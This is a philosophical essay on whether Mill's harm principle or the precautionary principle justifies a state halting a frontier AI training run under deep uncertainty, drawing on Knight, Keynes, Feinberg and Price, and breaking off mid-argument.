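# The Precautionary Principle and Mill's Harm Principle under Deep Uncertainty about AI

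## The two principles and the uncertainty they have to deal with

The harm principle and the precautionary principle are rules about when a state may restrict what people do. The harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may compel a person only to protect others. The precautionary principle spread through environmental and health policy in the late twentieth century. In its simplest form, it holds that governments should guard against serious threats before scientists have established them. The two principles support the same decision for most dangers, and both allow the state to stop a factory from poisoning a river. They can differ when a danger is grave but nobody can measure it, as with some of the dangers people fear from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

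Suppose a developer wants to train a model much stronger than any that exists. Some of the experts the government consults fear that the model could cause a catastrophe. Others think the fear is groundless, and there is no generally accepted estimate of the probability. The developer has broken no law and hurt nobody, and the model may help find new medicines if all goes well. The government has to decide before the training starts whether it may order the developer to wait.

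### What each principle asks

Mill's "one very simple principle" is that society may force an adult to act or refrain from acting only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good is not a sufficient reason, and neither is the opinion of others that the act would be wise or right. Those are reasons to argue or plead with people, but not to punish them. The rule covers the pressure of public opinion as well as the law. It protects conduct that affects only the person acting, or that affects others with their free and undeceived consent, and it extends to people who join together for a harmless purpose, as the founders of a company do. The developer can therefore claim its protection, but only up to a point, because the public has not consented to bear the consequences if the model goes wrong.

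In Mill's account, an act that harms others creates a prima facie case for punishment, but other considerations can defeat that case. People may behave better when left to their own discretion, or trying to control them may produce worse evils than it prevents. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, accordingly treats preventing harm to others as a necessary condition for state coercion.

The idea of precaution is looser. The article *Precautionary Principles* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums it up as "better safe than sorry" and traces it partly to regret over cases like asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Defenders of precaution conclude that uncertainty should not excuse inaction. Many add a moral concern for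 health, the environment and later generations, and some offer precaution as a rule of rational choice for people who lack probabilities. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* gives a rough version of this rule, in which decision-makers should, at least in some circumstances, care most about avoiding catastrophe, even if that means giving up substantial benefits. Official texts such as the Rio Declaration of 1992 and the Wingspread statement of 1998 differ in how much they require, so many writers now speak of precautionary principles in the plural.

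Mill's harm principle sets a necessary condition for coercion, while the precautionary principle gives a reason to act. If Mill's condition is not met, the state may not compel anyone, however good its other reasons. A person can hold both principles, and in many cases they do not conflict. A ban on solo mountaineering fails Mill's condition, and no one else faces a threat that would call for precaution. Loud music at night harms the neighbours, so the harm principle allows the state to restrain it, while the precautionary principle does not apply because it concerns serious threats. Government funding for AI safety research is a precaution that involves no compulsion beyond taxation. The principles conflict only when the state proposes to use force against a threat that is too uncertain to satisfy the harm principle but serious enough to satisfy the precautionary principle.

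Whether the developer's training run is such a case depends on how much certainty the harm principle requires, and scholars dispute what Mill meant by "a definite risk of damage". Some philosophers would deny that the two principles are rivals. Jensen, in *The moral foundation of the precautionary principle* (2002), treats precaution as an amendment to the harm principle that lets the state restrict people even without conclusive scientific evidence of a risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the harm principle as usually applied requires that the harm be severe, probable and imposed on people who did not choose it, and that the state's response be proportionate. The amendment relaxes only the requirement that the harm be probable. That narrows the disagreement, but it still matters because this requirement also protects people from a state that merely suspects them.

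### Grades of uncertainty

"Uncertain" covers several conditions, and a rule that works in one may fail in another. The standard distinction, between risk and uncertainty, comes from *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* by the American economist Frank Knight (1921). People face a risk when they know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. They face uncertainty in the strict sense when they do not know this, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Knight wrote that a measurable risk is so different from an unmeasurable one that it "is not in effect an uncertainty at ...".

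His examples show why he put it so strongly. Anyone can work out the odds of a fair die without throwing it. An insurer can't work out from first principles how many buildings in a town will burn, but can estimate the number from past fires. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but across many bottles a nearly constant share does, so the maker adds the loss to the price like any other cost. The contrasting case in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* is a manufacturer considering a large expansion of his factory. He can estimate the outcome, and perhaps how far to trust that estimate, but there is no set of sufficiently similar decisions to check either figure against.

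In *The General Theory of Employment*, the English economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette was not uncertain at all in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. The most uncertain were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." War came two and a half years later, and many people had feared it. People can foresee an event without being able to attach a probability to it. The economist John Kay makes the same point about the coronavirus pandemic. Before it broke out, he and Mervyn King had written that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay still thinks it senseless to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was.

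Later writers have divided the ground more finely. The table sets out five terms, with invented cases for illustration.

| Term | What the decision-maker knows | Everyday case | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (in the narrow sense) | The possible outcomes and their probabilities | An airline sells more tickets than seats, with years of records on how many passengers fail to turn up | A bank's fraud filter has blocked two honest payments in every thousand over a long period of steady use |
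| Bounded uncertainty | Only that a probability lies within some range | A surgeon puts the chance of a complication between 1 and 5 per cent and cannot narrow it | A safeguard fails in 1 to 10 per cent of attacks, depending on the attacker's skill, and nobody knows who will attack |
| Knightian uncertainty | The possible outcomes, but no probabilities | A couple open the first restaurant of its kind in their town | A much stronger model may or may not stay under its developer's control |
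| Ignorance | Not even the full list of possible outcomes | A family emigrate to a country that none of them has seen | A new model may have abilities for which nobody has thought to test |
| Deep uncertainty | Too little for informed people to agree on the causal model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes | A town argues over whether a bypass would relieve traffic or attract it, and what quiet streets are worth | Researchers dispute whether training could give a model aims of its own, how likely disaster is, and how to weigh it against medical progress |

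Deep uncertainty is an umbrella term, and a single case can involve several of the other categories at once. The boundaries between the categories are also not sharp. A probability range of 1.9 to 2 per cent is practically a risk, while a range of 1 to 99 per cent is hardly more useful than having no probability. Knight allowed for something like ignorance when he mentioned events so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

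A case can move from one row to another as people learn. Tests may reveal an unsuspected ability, and long use may provide statistics about a known one. This gives the government in the example a reason to wait for more evidence, but it does not settle whether the developer should be training in the meantime.

### Whether every event has a probability

Many economists reject the distinction. They hold that people always have probabilities, even without statistics, because a probability is a degree of belief revealed by their choices. The mathematician Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed this idea between the wars, and Leonard Savage, another statistician, later gave it an axiomatic form. Zappia recounts in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* that Savage's version led mainstream economists to regard uncertainty as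 measurable. Milton Friedman, quoted by Kay, denied that Knight's distinction was valid and said that economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

For example, we could offer an official a choice between two tickets. One pays $1,000 if the new model escapes its developer's control within a year, and the other pays $1,000 if a ball drawn from an urn of a hundred is red. We would vary the number of red balls until the official did not care which ticket she got. If that happened at seven red balls, her probability of an escape would be 7 per cent.

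The main argument that a rational person must have such numbers, and keep them consistent, uses a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the official would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the model escapes, and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if it does not. She spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever happens. Only someone whose probabilities for the two outcomes add up to one is safe from this.

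Kay replies that sensible people do not bet on most things. They say "I don't know" and keep their money, not least because whoever offers the bet may know more than they do. That is a good answer for a horse race, but it helps a government much less, because a government cannot avoid the choice. If it stops the training run, it gives up the benefits, and if it does nothing, it accepts the danger. Keynes observed that the need to act compels practical people to behave as though they had added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability, when they have done no such calculation.

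A better answer is that one can always infer a probability from a decision, but a probability obtained this way cannot also be the ground for that decision. Suppose the government values the benefits of the run at $10 billion and the loss from a catastrophe at $10 trillion. If it simply compares expected gains and losses, it should forbid the run when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10 billion divided by 10 trillion, or one in a thousand. An observer can then infer that the government acted as if the probability were above one in a thousand if it forbids the run, and below that if it allows the run.

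A follower of Savage would object that the officials should settle their odds, using tickets and urns, before they decide. But the axioms require only that each official's odds be consistent, so one official could arrive at one in a hundred and another at one in a hundred thousand. With the figures above, the first would forbid the run and the second would permit it. The theory doesn't determine which of them the developer should have to obey.

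Knight describes two men who have to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The first knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, so he must treat red as an even chance. The second knows that there are three red balls to every black one, so he puts the chance of red at 75 per cent. Only the second man's estimate is based on the proportion of red balls in the urn.

Knight conceded that his distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when someone faces a single case in isolation, because the person forms an estimate and acts on it either way. He added that few cases are really isolated, since gains and losses even out over a lifetime, except when a decision stakes a person's whole fortune or life. A catastrophe that ended humanity would be that exception on the largest scale, because no later gains could make up for the loss.

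Even so, his concession concerns people who decide for themselves, such as a manufacturer who risks his own business on a hunch. The origin of the number matters a great deal when a government acts on an official's hunch, because it imposes that hunch on a developer who may have a different one and on a public that may suffer if the official is too relaxed.

### Five tests

Five questions cover what a state needs from a rule in the developer's case. Several of them draw on Mill's opening chapter, but critics and defenders of precaution raise them too, so they do not favor either principle.

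1. Does the rule give a verdict without probabilities? The government must reach a decision, and silence amounts to permission. A vague rule can fail here as badly as one that asks for figures nobody has. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, record the complaint that current formulations of the precautionary principle are too vague and ambiguous to guide decisions.

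2. Does it stay consistent when the remedy is also dangerous? An order to wait might hand the lead to a less careful developer abroad, or delay a treatment that would have saved lives. Mill allowed for this when he excused the state from enforcing responsibility where control would do more harm than good, though he assumed that somebody could compare the two.

3. Does it screen out idle fears? Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and sincerity is no guide: Mill recalled that perfectly genuine abhorrence once led people to burn magicians. The usual filter is a plausibility threshold, a minimum of credibility that a threat must have before the rule takes notice of it. The hard part is to set one without quietly relying on the missing probabilities. One proposal that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, from the philosopher David Resnik, is to ask for scientific arguments and judge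 them by such things as coherence, precedent and explanatory power.

4. Can the state justify the rule to the people it restrains? An opinion about conduct that has no reasons behind it counts, for Mill, only as "one person's preference", and if many people share it, it is still only many people's preference. The developer may fairly ask for more than a report of how worried the officials feel. So may the people who would bear the harm if the officials let the run go ahead.

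5. Does it limit abuse? Rulers who protect the weak from attack are themselves dangerous, and Mill thought elections an insufficient cure, because a majority can oppress as well as a king. He also thought that little except lack of power had ever stopped people from imposing their opinions on others. Power over AI training could tempt officials who want the strongest models for the state, and rival companies that would profit from a competitor's delay.

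## What Mill meant by "a definite risk of damage"

The phrase comes from the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill answers the objection that no conduct concerns only the person who engages in it, since nobody lives in isolation. A man who ruins his health or wastes his money hurts the people who depend on him and leaves the community a little poorer. Mill admits this, but replies that the man becomes answerable to society when his folly leads him to break "a distinct and assignable obligation" to someone. A spendthrift who can't pay his debts may deserve punishment for failing his creditors, but not for his extravagance. He would be just as much to blame if he had put their money into the most prudent investment.

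Mill then turns from creditors to the public. He argues that the law should not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but should punish a soldier or policeman who is drunk on duty, because he has made himself unfit for "some definite duty incumbent on him to the public". He concludes more generally that whenever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public, the case moves from the province of liberty to that of morality or law.

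Mill contrasts a definite risk of damage with "merely contingent" or "constructive" injury. (Lawyers call something constructive when a court infers it instead of finding it as a fact.) A person causes this kind of injury when he harms society without violating any specific duty to the public or perceptibly hurting any identifiable person except himself. Mill thinks society can tolerate such injury for the sake of freedom.

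The developer who wants to train a much stronger model poses a danger that nobody can measure. Whether that danger is a "definite risk" depends on the meaning of "definite", which can be read in at least three ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reading | A risk is definite when | A case that qualifies | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinate | Someone breaks a specific duty or endangers an identifiable person | A lifeguard leaves his post at a quiet pool | A gambler sets his neighbours a bad example |
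| Evidential | Good evidence shows that the danger is real | Engineers find cracks in a dam but cannot say when it will give way | Villagers have a bad feeling about a dam that passed its inspection |
| Probabilistic | The damage is likely, or people can calculate its chance | Accident records show how often lorries with worn brakes crash | A dam has cracks, but its design is so new that nobody can put odds on a collapse |

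### Testing the readings against the text

The surrounding text favours the determinate reading. Mill introduces the clause with "in short", so he is summing up the cases he has just described, each of which involves a failure of duty. A few lines earlier, he also calls the policeman's duty "definite", where the word can only mean "specific". The example of the drunken policeman fits this reading too. Mill does not ask how likely a crime was on the man's beat that night, and there may have been none, but it is definite what he owed and to whom.

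A strict version of this reading, which always requires an identifiable victim, cannot be right because it would make the words "or to the public" redundant. A breach of a specific duty to the public must therefore be enough by itself. Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, gives a reason why it should be. Mill writes of rules that protect people "individually or collectively", and Ten takes the core of Mill's idea of harm to be breaking rules that no society could survive without, such as those against violence and theft. Someone who exposed the whole population to a lethal danger would break such a rule, even if nobody could say who would die.

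The determinate reading is weakest in explaining where the duty comes from. Mill says people must not injure certain interests of others that ought to count as rights, whether by law or by tacit understanding. If a legislature can create the duty simply by passing a statute, every risk becomes definite as soon as the law forbids it, and the phrase "a definite risk of damage" no longer limits anything. A defender can reply that, because Mill says "ought", the legislature has to show that the interest deserves to count as a right, and it can get this wrong.

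One case in the fifth chapter suits the evidential reading better. Mill would leave ordinary drinkers alone, but he would place a man convicted of drunken violence under a special restriction, with a penalty if he gets drunk again. There is no identifiable victim, and the man has no special duty to stay sober until the law gives him one. Only his record separates him from other drinkers. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, explains the restriction by the significant probability, revealed by the man's history, that he will become violent. Mill's wording elsewhere in the chapter also fits this reading, since he lets an officer turn someone back from a bridge "ascertained" to be unsafe and stop a person who is "evidently" preparing a crime.

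But another case in the same chapter counts against the evidential reading. Mill held that bringing a child into the world without the "ordinary chances" of a desirable existence is a crime against that child. He added that the state may legitimately forbid a couple to marry unless they can show that they have the means to support a family. Such laws, which few people would defend today, let the state restrict a couple without proving anything about that particular couple. Mill could accept this because he thought that parents owe their children a specific duty, which is what the determinate reading would predict.

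One good piece of evidence for the probabilistic reading also comes from the fifth chapter, where Mill says that only "damage, or probability of damage" to the interests of others can justify interference. But he sets no minimum probability, and he is stating only a necessary condition, since he immediately adds that interference is often wrong even when others do suffer, as when a candidate loses a competitive examination. In the original clause, "definite" also describes damage, and "definite damage" cannot mean "probable damage". Reading "definite risk" as a chance that people can calculate is no better supported, because none of Mill's examples contains a figure, and one conviction for violence is not enough to calculate a probability.

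The restatement does rule out the reading that the state must prove damage will occur, since a probability of damage is enough. Mill had changed his mind about what he meant by a probability.

### Mill on ignorance and probability

In 1843, Mill attacked the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's method of calculating probabilities in *A System of Logic*, his treatise on scientific reasoning. To find the probability of an event, Laplace listed the possible cases, treated them as equally probable if he had no reason to think one more likely than another, and divided the number of favourable cases by the total. Mill objected that people may call two events equally probable only if experience has shown that they happen equally often. *Mill's Conversion* (Skyrms, 2018) quotes Mill's remark that it would take strong evidence to persuade a rational person that "our ignorance can be coined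 into science".

Mill withdrew this view in the second edition, in 1846. If he had kept it, it would have strongly supported the critics of speculative regulation, because nobody has observed how often powerful AI models cause catastrophes. Skyrms attributes Mill's change of mind partly to letters from the astronomer John Herschel. Herschel pointed out that no card player has seen spades turn up as trumps exactly as often as hearts, yet every card player thinks the chances are equal. Mill answered that other critics had already persuaded him to reconsider the chapter.

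In the revised chapter, *Of The Calculation Of Chances*, Mill defines the probability of an event as how much ground someone has for expecting it. It is not a quality of the event, which is certain either to happen or not. He imagines a box of white, black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person who has to bet has no reason to expect one colour more than another, so the odds are two to one against white. Mill now calls this "a probability fit to be made a basis of conduct".

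Mill kept part of his earlier position. He could think of no case outside games of chance in which people should be satisfied with such an estimate. The slightest reason to suspect that the box held more white balls would overturn it, and he thought a small improvement in the data was worth more than the most elaborate calculation from poor data. He was scathing about mathematicians who argued that a large enough panel of judges would almost certainly reach the right verdict, because whatever misled one judge would probably mislead most of the others. An average of AI experts' guesses has the same problem if the experts have all read the same papers.

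*Of The Calculation Of Chances* also ranks knowledge of causes above counts of past events. Mill held that one occurrence of an event gives us reason to expect another only because it proves that an adequate cause exists or is liable to exist. People can therefore have grounds for expecting something that has never happened, if they know of a cause that could produce it. But he admitted that nearly all the usable figures of his day, such as those for deaths, fires and shipwrecks, came from counting.

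This creates a problem for the probabilistic reading. On Mill's mature view, a person who knows almost nothing can still assign a probability by counting the possibilities. If that kind of probability makes a risk definite, then any imaginable danger is definite. If the probability must rest on observed frequencies or known causes, then the evidence makes the risk definite, as the evidential reading holds.

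The chapter gives the evidential reading some support, but only indirectly. It would be odd for someone who thought ignorance a poor basis for a bet to think it a good basis for coercing other people. But the chapter is about what a person should expect and how he should act on it, and Mill does not discuss there what the state may forbid. His concession to Laplace also helps the other side a little, because he allowed that people who have to choose may act on very thin grounds, and a government that must decide about a training run is in that position.

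Mill's other retraction concerns how much a warning can establish. Laplace imagined a witness who lies one time in ten and who reports that someone has drawn the only white ball from an urn that also holds 999 black ones. In 10,000 draws, the white ball would come up about 10 times, and the witness would report it truthfully 9 times. A black ball would come up 9,990 times, and he would falsely report white 999 times. Only 9 of his 1,008 reports of a white ball would be true, less than 1 per cent. Skyrms recounts that Mill first called this result "entirely fallacious" and gave way only after a second letter from Herschel. The state therefore cannot judge an alarm by the reliability of the person who raises it alone. It also needs some idea of how likely the danger was beforehand, and there is no agreed figure for an AI catastrophe.

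### Which reading the critics of AI regulation need

On the determinate reading, a danger to everyone can be a definite risk even if nobody can calculate the odds, because a duty not to expose the public to a lethal danger without its consent is at least as specific as a policeman's duty to stay sober. The danger would also have to be specific. The possibility that a particular model will escape its developer's control could qualify, but the possibility that AI will gradually make people lazier looks much more like constructive injury.

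Critics who object that the state is acting on speculation therefore need the evidential or the probabilistic reading, because if "definite" only means "determinate", a risk can be definite even when nobody has demonstrated the danger. The probabilistic reading would suit them best, since there is no agreed probability of catastrophe, but it has the least support in the text and would rule out too many justified interventions. In the asbestos case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, it would have protected the sellers until somebody could calculate the rate of lung disease.

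The critics have a stronger case if they adopt a moderate evidential reading, which requires the state to show that a cause adequate to produce the damage exists or is likely to exist, but not to quantify the risk. They can then argue that the state has not shown this for the gravest AI dangers, though that is a factual claim that Mill's phrase alone can't settle.

The idea of constructive injury helps the critics less than they might expect. Mill had in mind people who fail to take proper care of themselves and so contribute less to society than they might. He thought this tolerable because it is an "inconvenience" that society can bear. Losing control of its most powerful machines would be more than society could bear. The critics can reply that this assumes the danger is real, which is the point in dispute, and that the losses from restraint are certain. That reply is fair, but it depends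 on the evidence about AI, not on Mill's tolerance of constructive injury.

The most defensible interpretation combines two of the readings. The clause itself refers to determinate risks, as its context shows. But that reading alone doesn't exclude idle fears, because anyone can describe a specific danger to everybody without any reason to believe in it. Mill's demand for a "probability of damage" does exclude them if "probability" has the sense it has in his *Logic*, a degree of ground for expecting something. The state then needs real grounds for expecting damage, but it doesn't need to measure the risk. Mill never says how strong the grounds must be, or whether they may be weaker when the harm would be worse. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg later answered the second question with a sliding scale.

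Even a definite risk gives the state only a prima facie case for a ban. Mill places such cases in the province of "morality or law", so the proper response may be public disapproval rather than a ban.

### Why a commercial developer has less shelter

All this matters less to a company that sells AI than to a private citizen, because Mill never placed commerce within the province of liberty. He calls trade "a social act" because anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests and so comes, in principle, within society's jurisdiction. He treats "production for purposes of trade" the same way, and that would cover training a model to sell it.

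Mill supported free trade, but on separate grounds. He argued that buyers get cheaper and better goods when producers are free and customers can go elsewhere. He thought restraints on trade were wrong "solely because they do not really produce the results" that governments want from them, so this objection would not apply to a restraint that did produce those results.

A person who drinks at home can therefore refuse to discuss whether prohibition would be good for society, since his conduct is none of society's business. The developer cannot refuse that kind of discussion and has to win the argument about consequences. Riley says traders have a permission to compete, which is much weaker than a right to do as one likes. Ten goes further and finds no necessary connection between Mill's liberalism and laissez-faire; one could even combine that liberalism with socialism.

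Some of Mill's examples resemble modern product regulation. He discusses public control to prevent the adulteration of goods, sanitary precautions, and employers' duties to protect workers in dangerous occupations. People may disagree about how far such controls should go, but he calls it "in principle undeniable" that the state may impose them. Essential Scholars' *Mill's Harm Principle* (2023) likewise takes him to hold that these regulations do not violate liberty. Mill also thought that liquor dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil, which entitled the state to demand guarantees from them that would otherwise infringe their liberty.

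A broader passage in the fifth chapter could also apply to developers. Mill writes that the state must keep "a vigilant control" over any power it allows one person to have over others. He was thinking of husbands and fathers, and he complained that people mistake such power for liberty. A company whose model decides on loans or medical care for millions of people also holds power over others, and it can't defend that power simply by appealing to its own freedom.

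Mill still gives the developer some protection. He requires some probability of damage, and he counts every restraint as an evil in itself, so the benefits of a restraint must outweigh that evil. Three other claims are stronger than the claim to sell.

Mill wanted complete freedom of opinion on all subjects, including scientific ones, so the state may not stop people from thinking about how to build a stronger model or arguing that someone should build it. But the freedom to hold a theory doesn't entitle a chemist to test it by releasing a gas in a crowded street, and it wouldn't entitle a developer to carry out a training run that endangered the public.

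Publication has a similar claim. Riley thinks that expression always carries some risk to others, such as to their reputations, but that Mill treats it almost as if it were self-regarding because coercion would nearly always do more harm than good. This reasoning would normally protect a paper on training methods. It is less clear whether it protects a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run the model. Releasing weights communicates something to other researchers but also provides a working tool, and Mill never had to consider anything that did both.

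The buyer may have the best claim. Mill objected to bans on alcohol and opium because they infringed the liberty of people who wanted to buy them. A biologist who wants a better model for harmless research can make the same complaint if the state keeps it from her. But Mill limits this complaint to interference meant to make a commodity hard to obtain. If the danger lies in the training itself, the state is protecting bystanders from how the developer makes the product. The biologist then has no more right to insist on the model than a shopper has to insist on cheap goods from a factory that poisons its neighbours.

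### Whether the state may restrain only those who cause harm

Even if the risk is definite and the developer has no special protection, it may object that somebody else would do the damage. For example, a criminal might use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and the developer would say that the state should go after the criminal. Scholars have argued about this kind of objection since the 1970s. One interpretation of the harm principle allows the state to interfere only with conduct that itself causes harm, while the other allows it to interfere with any conduct if doing so prevents harm to others.

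Mark Tunick defended a strict form of the causal interpretation in 2024. He relied on Mill's evidence to a royal commission about the Contagious Diseases Acts, which subjected prostitutes to compulsory medical examination to limit the spread of disease. Mill objected that the male clients, not the prostitutes, infected innocent third parties. Tunick concluded that the state may coerce only the proximate cause of a harm, meaning the person whose conduct leads to it without another person's free choice in between. He found the same idea in Mill's view that people may publish dangerous opinions even if a reader might act on them.

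Saunders, in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, replies that Mill did not rule out interference with the women. Mill told the commission that if the law required examinations, it should apply them to men as well as women, or to men instead. He objected that the Acts singled the women out. On speech, Mill allowed the state to punish someone for instigating a crime that another person then commits, if there is "at least a probable connexion" between the instigation and the crime.

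The drunken policeman is also a problem for Tunick, because the burglar is the proximate cause of the burglary. Saunders concedes that Tunick might call the policeman the proximate cause of the public's loss of the protection it had a right to expect. It is harder for Tunick to explain an 1868 letter in which Mill urged stronger efforts against people who receive stolen goods, on the ground that professional thieves could not exist without them.

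Saunders's examples are compatible with the view that the state may interfere wherever this would prevent harm, but he does not claim that they prove it. They also fit an intermediate view, on which a person is liable to interference if his conduct forms part of the chain of events that leads to the harm. Ten goes further and argues that Mill needs a principle about preventing harm, because Mill thought that the law may compel people to save a life, and a passer-by who ignores a drowning man has not caused the drowning if someone else pushed the man in.

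For frontier AI, the answer depends on how the damage would come about. If a model escaped its developer's control and no other person intervened, the developer would be the proximate cause, and even Tunick's interpretation would let the state restrain the developer. If a criminal misused the model, Tunick's interpretation would tend to protect the developer, but the intermediate view would not. The intermediate view would also let the state restrain the companies that supply chips to a reckless developer, because the developer could not carry on without them, roughly as thieves depend on receivers of stolen goods. Only the widest interpretation would let the state compel a company with no part in the dangerous project to help stop it, for example by lending its engineers.

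## Applying the harm principle when probabilities are unknown

Mill left open how strong the grounds for expecting damage must be. Joel Feinberg took up this question in *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of four volumes on what a state may make criminal. His answer works well as long as someone can estimate the probabilities.

### Feinberg's sliding scale

Feinberg revised the harm principle before applying it to risk. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he explained that an act harms someone in the relevant sense only if it both sets back that person's interests and violates his rights. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but nobody has violated his rights.

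Feinberg also changed the principle's role. Edwards argues in *Harm Principles* that, in Mill's version, the purpose of preventing harm removes an objection to a law but doesn't give the state a reason to pass it. For Feinberg, the need to prevent harm is always a reason in favour of a law, though other reasons may outweigh it. This brings his version closer to the precautionary principle.

In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg counted an "unreasonable risk of harm" alongside harm itself. *Harm to Others* contains his rules for deciding which risks are unreasonable. The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before the state may prohibit the conduct that threatens it. The more valuable the conduct is, to the person and to others, the more risk is reasonable. An ambulance driver may therefore take a corner at a speed that would be unreasonable for someone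 late for lunch.

We can write these rules as a formula:

**Restrain if p × L > B**

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss if it happens, and B is what people give up because of the restraint. Dividing both sides by L shows that the state should restrain when p is greater than the threshold B/L. The government that weighed $10 billion of benefits against a $10 trillion catastrophe used this rule. If B is 1, the threshold falls as the loss grows.

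| Loss if the harm happens (L) | Threshold probability (B/L) | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 per cent | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |

The more valuable the conduct, the more probable the harm must be before the state should step in. If the conduct's value, B, rises from 1 to 20, the threshold probability for a loss of 1,000 rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent. For a loss of 10, it rises to 200 per cent, so the state should not step in even if the harm is certain.

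The formula is stricter than Feinberg's rules, which require only that the probability threshold fall as the harm gets worse. Multiplying p by L implies that a harm ten times as bad needs exactly a tenth of the probability. Someone could accept Feinberg's rules and still think that the threshold should fall faster than that for a disaster from which nobody could recover.

American lawyers call this comparison the Learned Hand test, after the judge who used it in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a runaway barge had been negligent. Simons (2007) explains in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis and Tradeoffs* that, under this test, people should take a precaution if, and only if, it costs less than the expected injury it prevents. A court applies the test after an accident, whereas Feinberg's legislature has to decide whether to forbid the conduct before there is an accident to study.

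In the Hand test, p should include only the reduction in risk. If an order to wait would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, the government should set p at 0.1 per cent, because the other 0.2 per cent would remain even with the order.

B includes more than the developer's lost profits and the patients' delayed medicines. Edwards describes harms that the criminal law causes before anybody breaks it. For example, people may give up lawful projects because they fear prosecution for something similar. A ban on dangerous training runs could scare researchers away from safe ones. Feinberg also counts the interest in liberty itself. He admits that once the harm principle has all these supplementary rules, it loses "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

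### Price's low bar for AI

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has applied the sliding scale to AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and attend to present harms. He wrote that leading scientists had warned of the danger and that the editors could not be nearly certain enough to dismiss it. He granted that major figures disagreed. But wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, so he put the heavier burden of proof on those who want to set it aside.

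Price looks to engineering for a standard of acceptable risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks AI calls for a much stricter standard than the managers' target, and suggests using the accident rate in commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the human species.

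The state could not make the aviation safety standard a condition for permitting AI training runs. Airlines can demonstrate their safety because they make more than thirty million flights a year. No developer will ever have a record of that many training runs, so a government that insisted on the aviation standard would forbid every run.

But Price's conclusion is about which dangers people should take seriously, and he does not propose a ban. Taking a danger seriously burdens people much less than coercion does. Suppose that a ban imposes a burden of 1 and an inquiry a burden of 0.01. If the possible loss is 100,000, the probability threshold is 1 in 100,000 for the ban and 1 in 10 million for the inquiry. The low threshold is therefore a good argument for funding research and listening to warnings, but a weaker one for stopping anyone.

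One of Price's own comparisons supports this distinction. Criminal courts place the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm. Ordering a developer to do something is also coercive, and does some harm if the danger turns out not to be real. That harm is smaller than the harm of imprisoning an innocent person, especially if the order is only to wait, so the state needn't meet the criminal standard. But it still needs stronger reasons than an inquiry would require.

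### Where the formula breaks down

The formula can settle whether the state should restrain conduct even when the probability of harm is quite uncertain. Suppose the experts agree only that the chance of harm lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20, and that B is 1. If the loss would be 10, the threshold is 1 in 10, which is above the whole range, so the state should allow the conduct. If the loss would be 100,000, the threshold is 1 in 100,000, which is below the whole range, so the state should restrain it. The true probability matters only when the threshold falls within the range, as it does if the loss would be 1,000 and the threshold is therefore 1 in 1,000.

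So a government needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value, but people dispute even this in the developer's case. Those who think the fear of catastrophe is groundless will not accept a lower bound of 1 in 10,000, or any other figure that would settle the matter. Without some bound on p, the government has no product to compare with B.

The formula also does too little to exclude far-fetched dangers. A man might warn the government that a new radio telescope will attract hostile visitors from another star, who will exterminate humanity. If officials reply that the chance is less than one in a trillion, he can answer that the loss includes every generation that would otherwise have lived, so L is larger than a trillion. Whatever probability they name, he can describe a loss large enough to outweigh it. If he says the loss is infinite, any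 probability above zero is enough.

The Uehiro Centre's *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, made this kind of argument about the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the world. The post granted that this was very unlikely but maintained that nobody has the right to gamble with all present and future goodness, however small the risk. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but that doesn't refute the argument, because an unlikely disaster would probably not have happened anyway.

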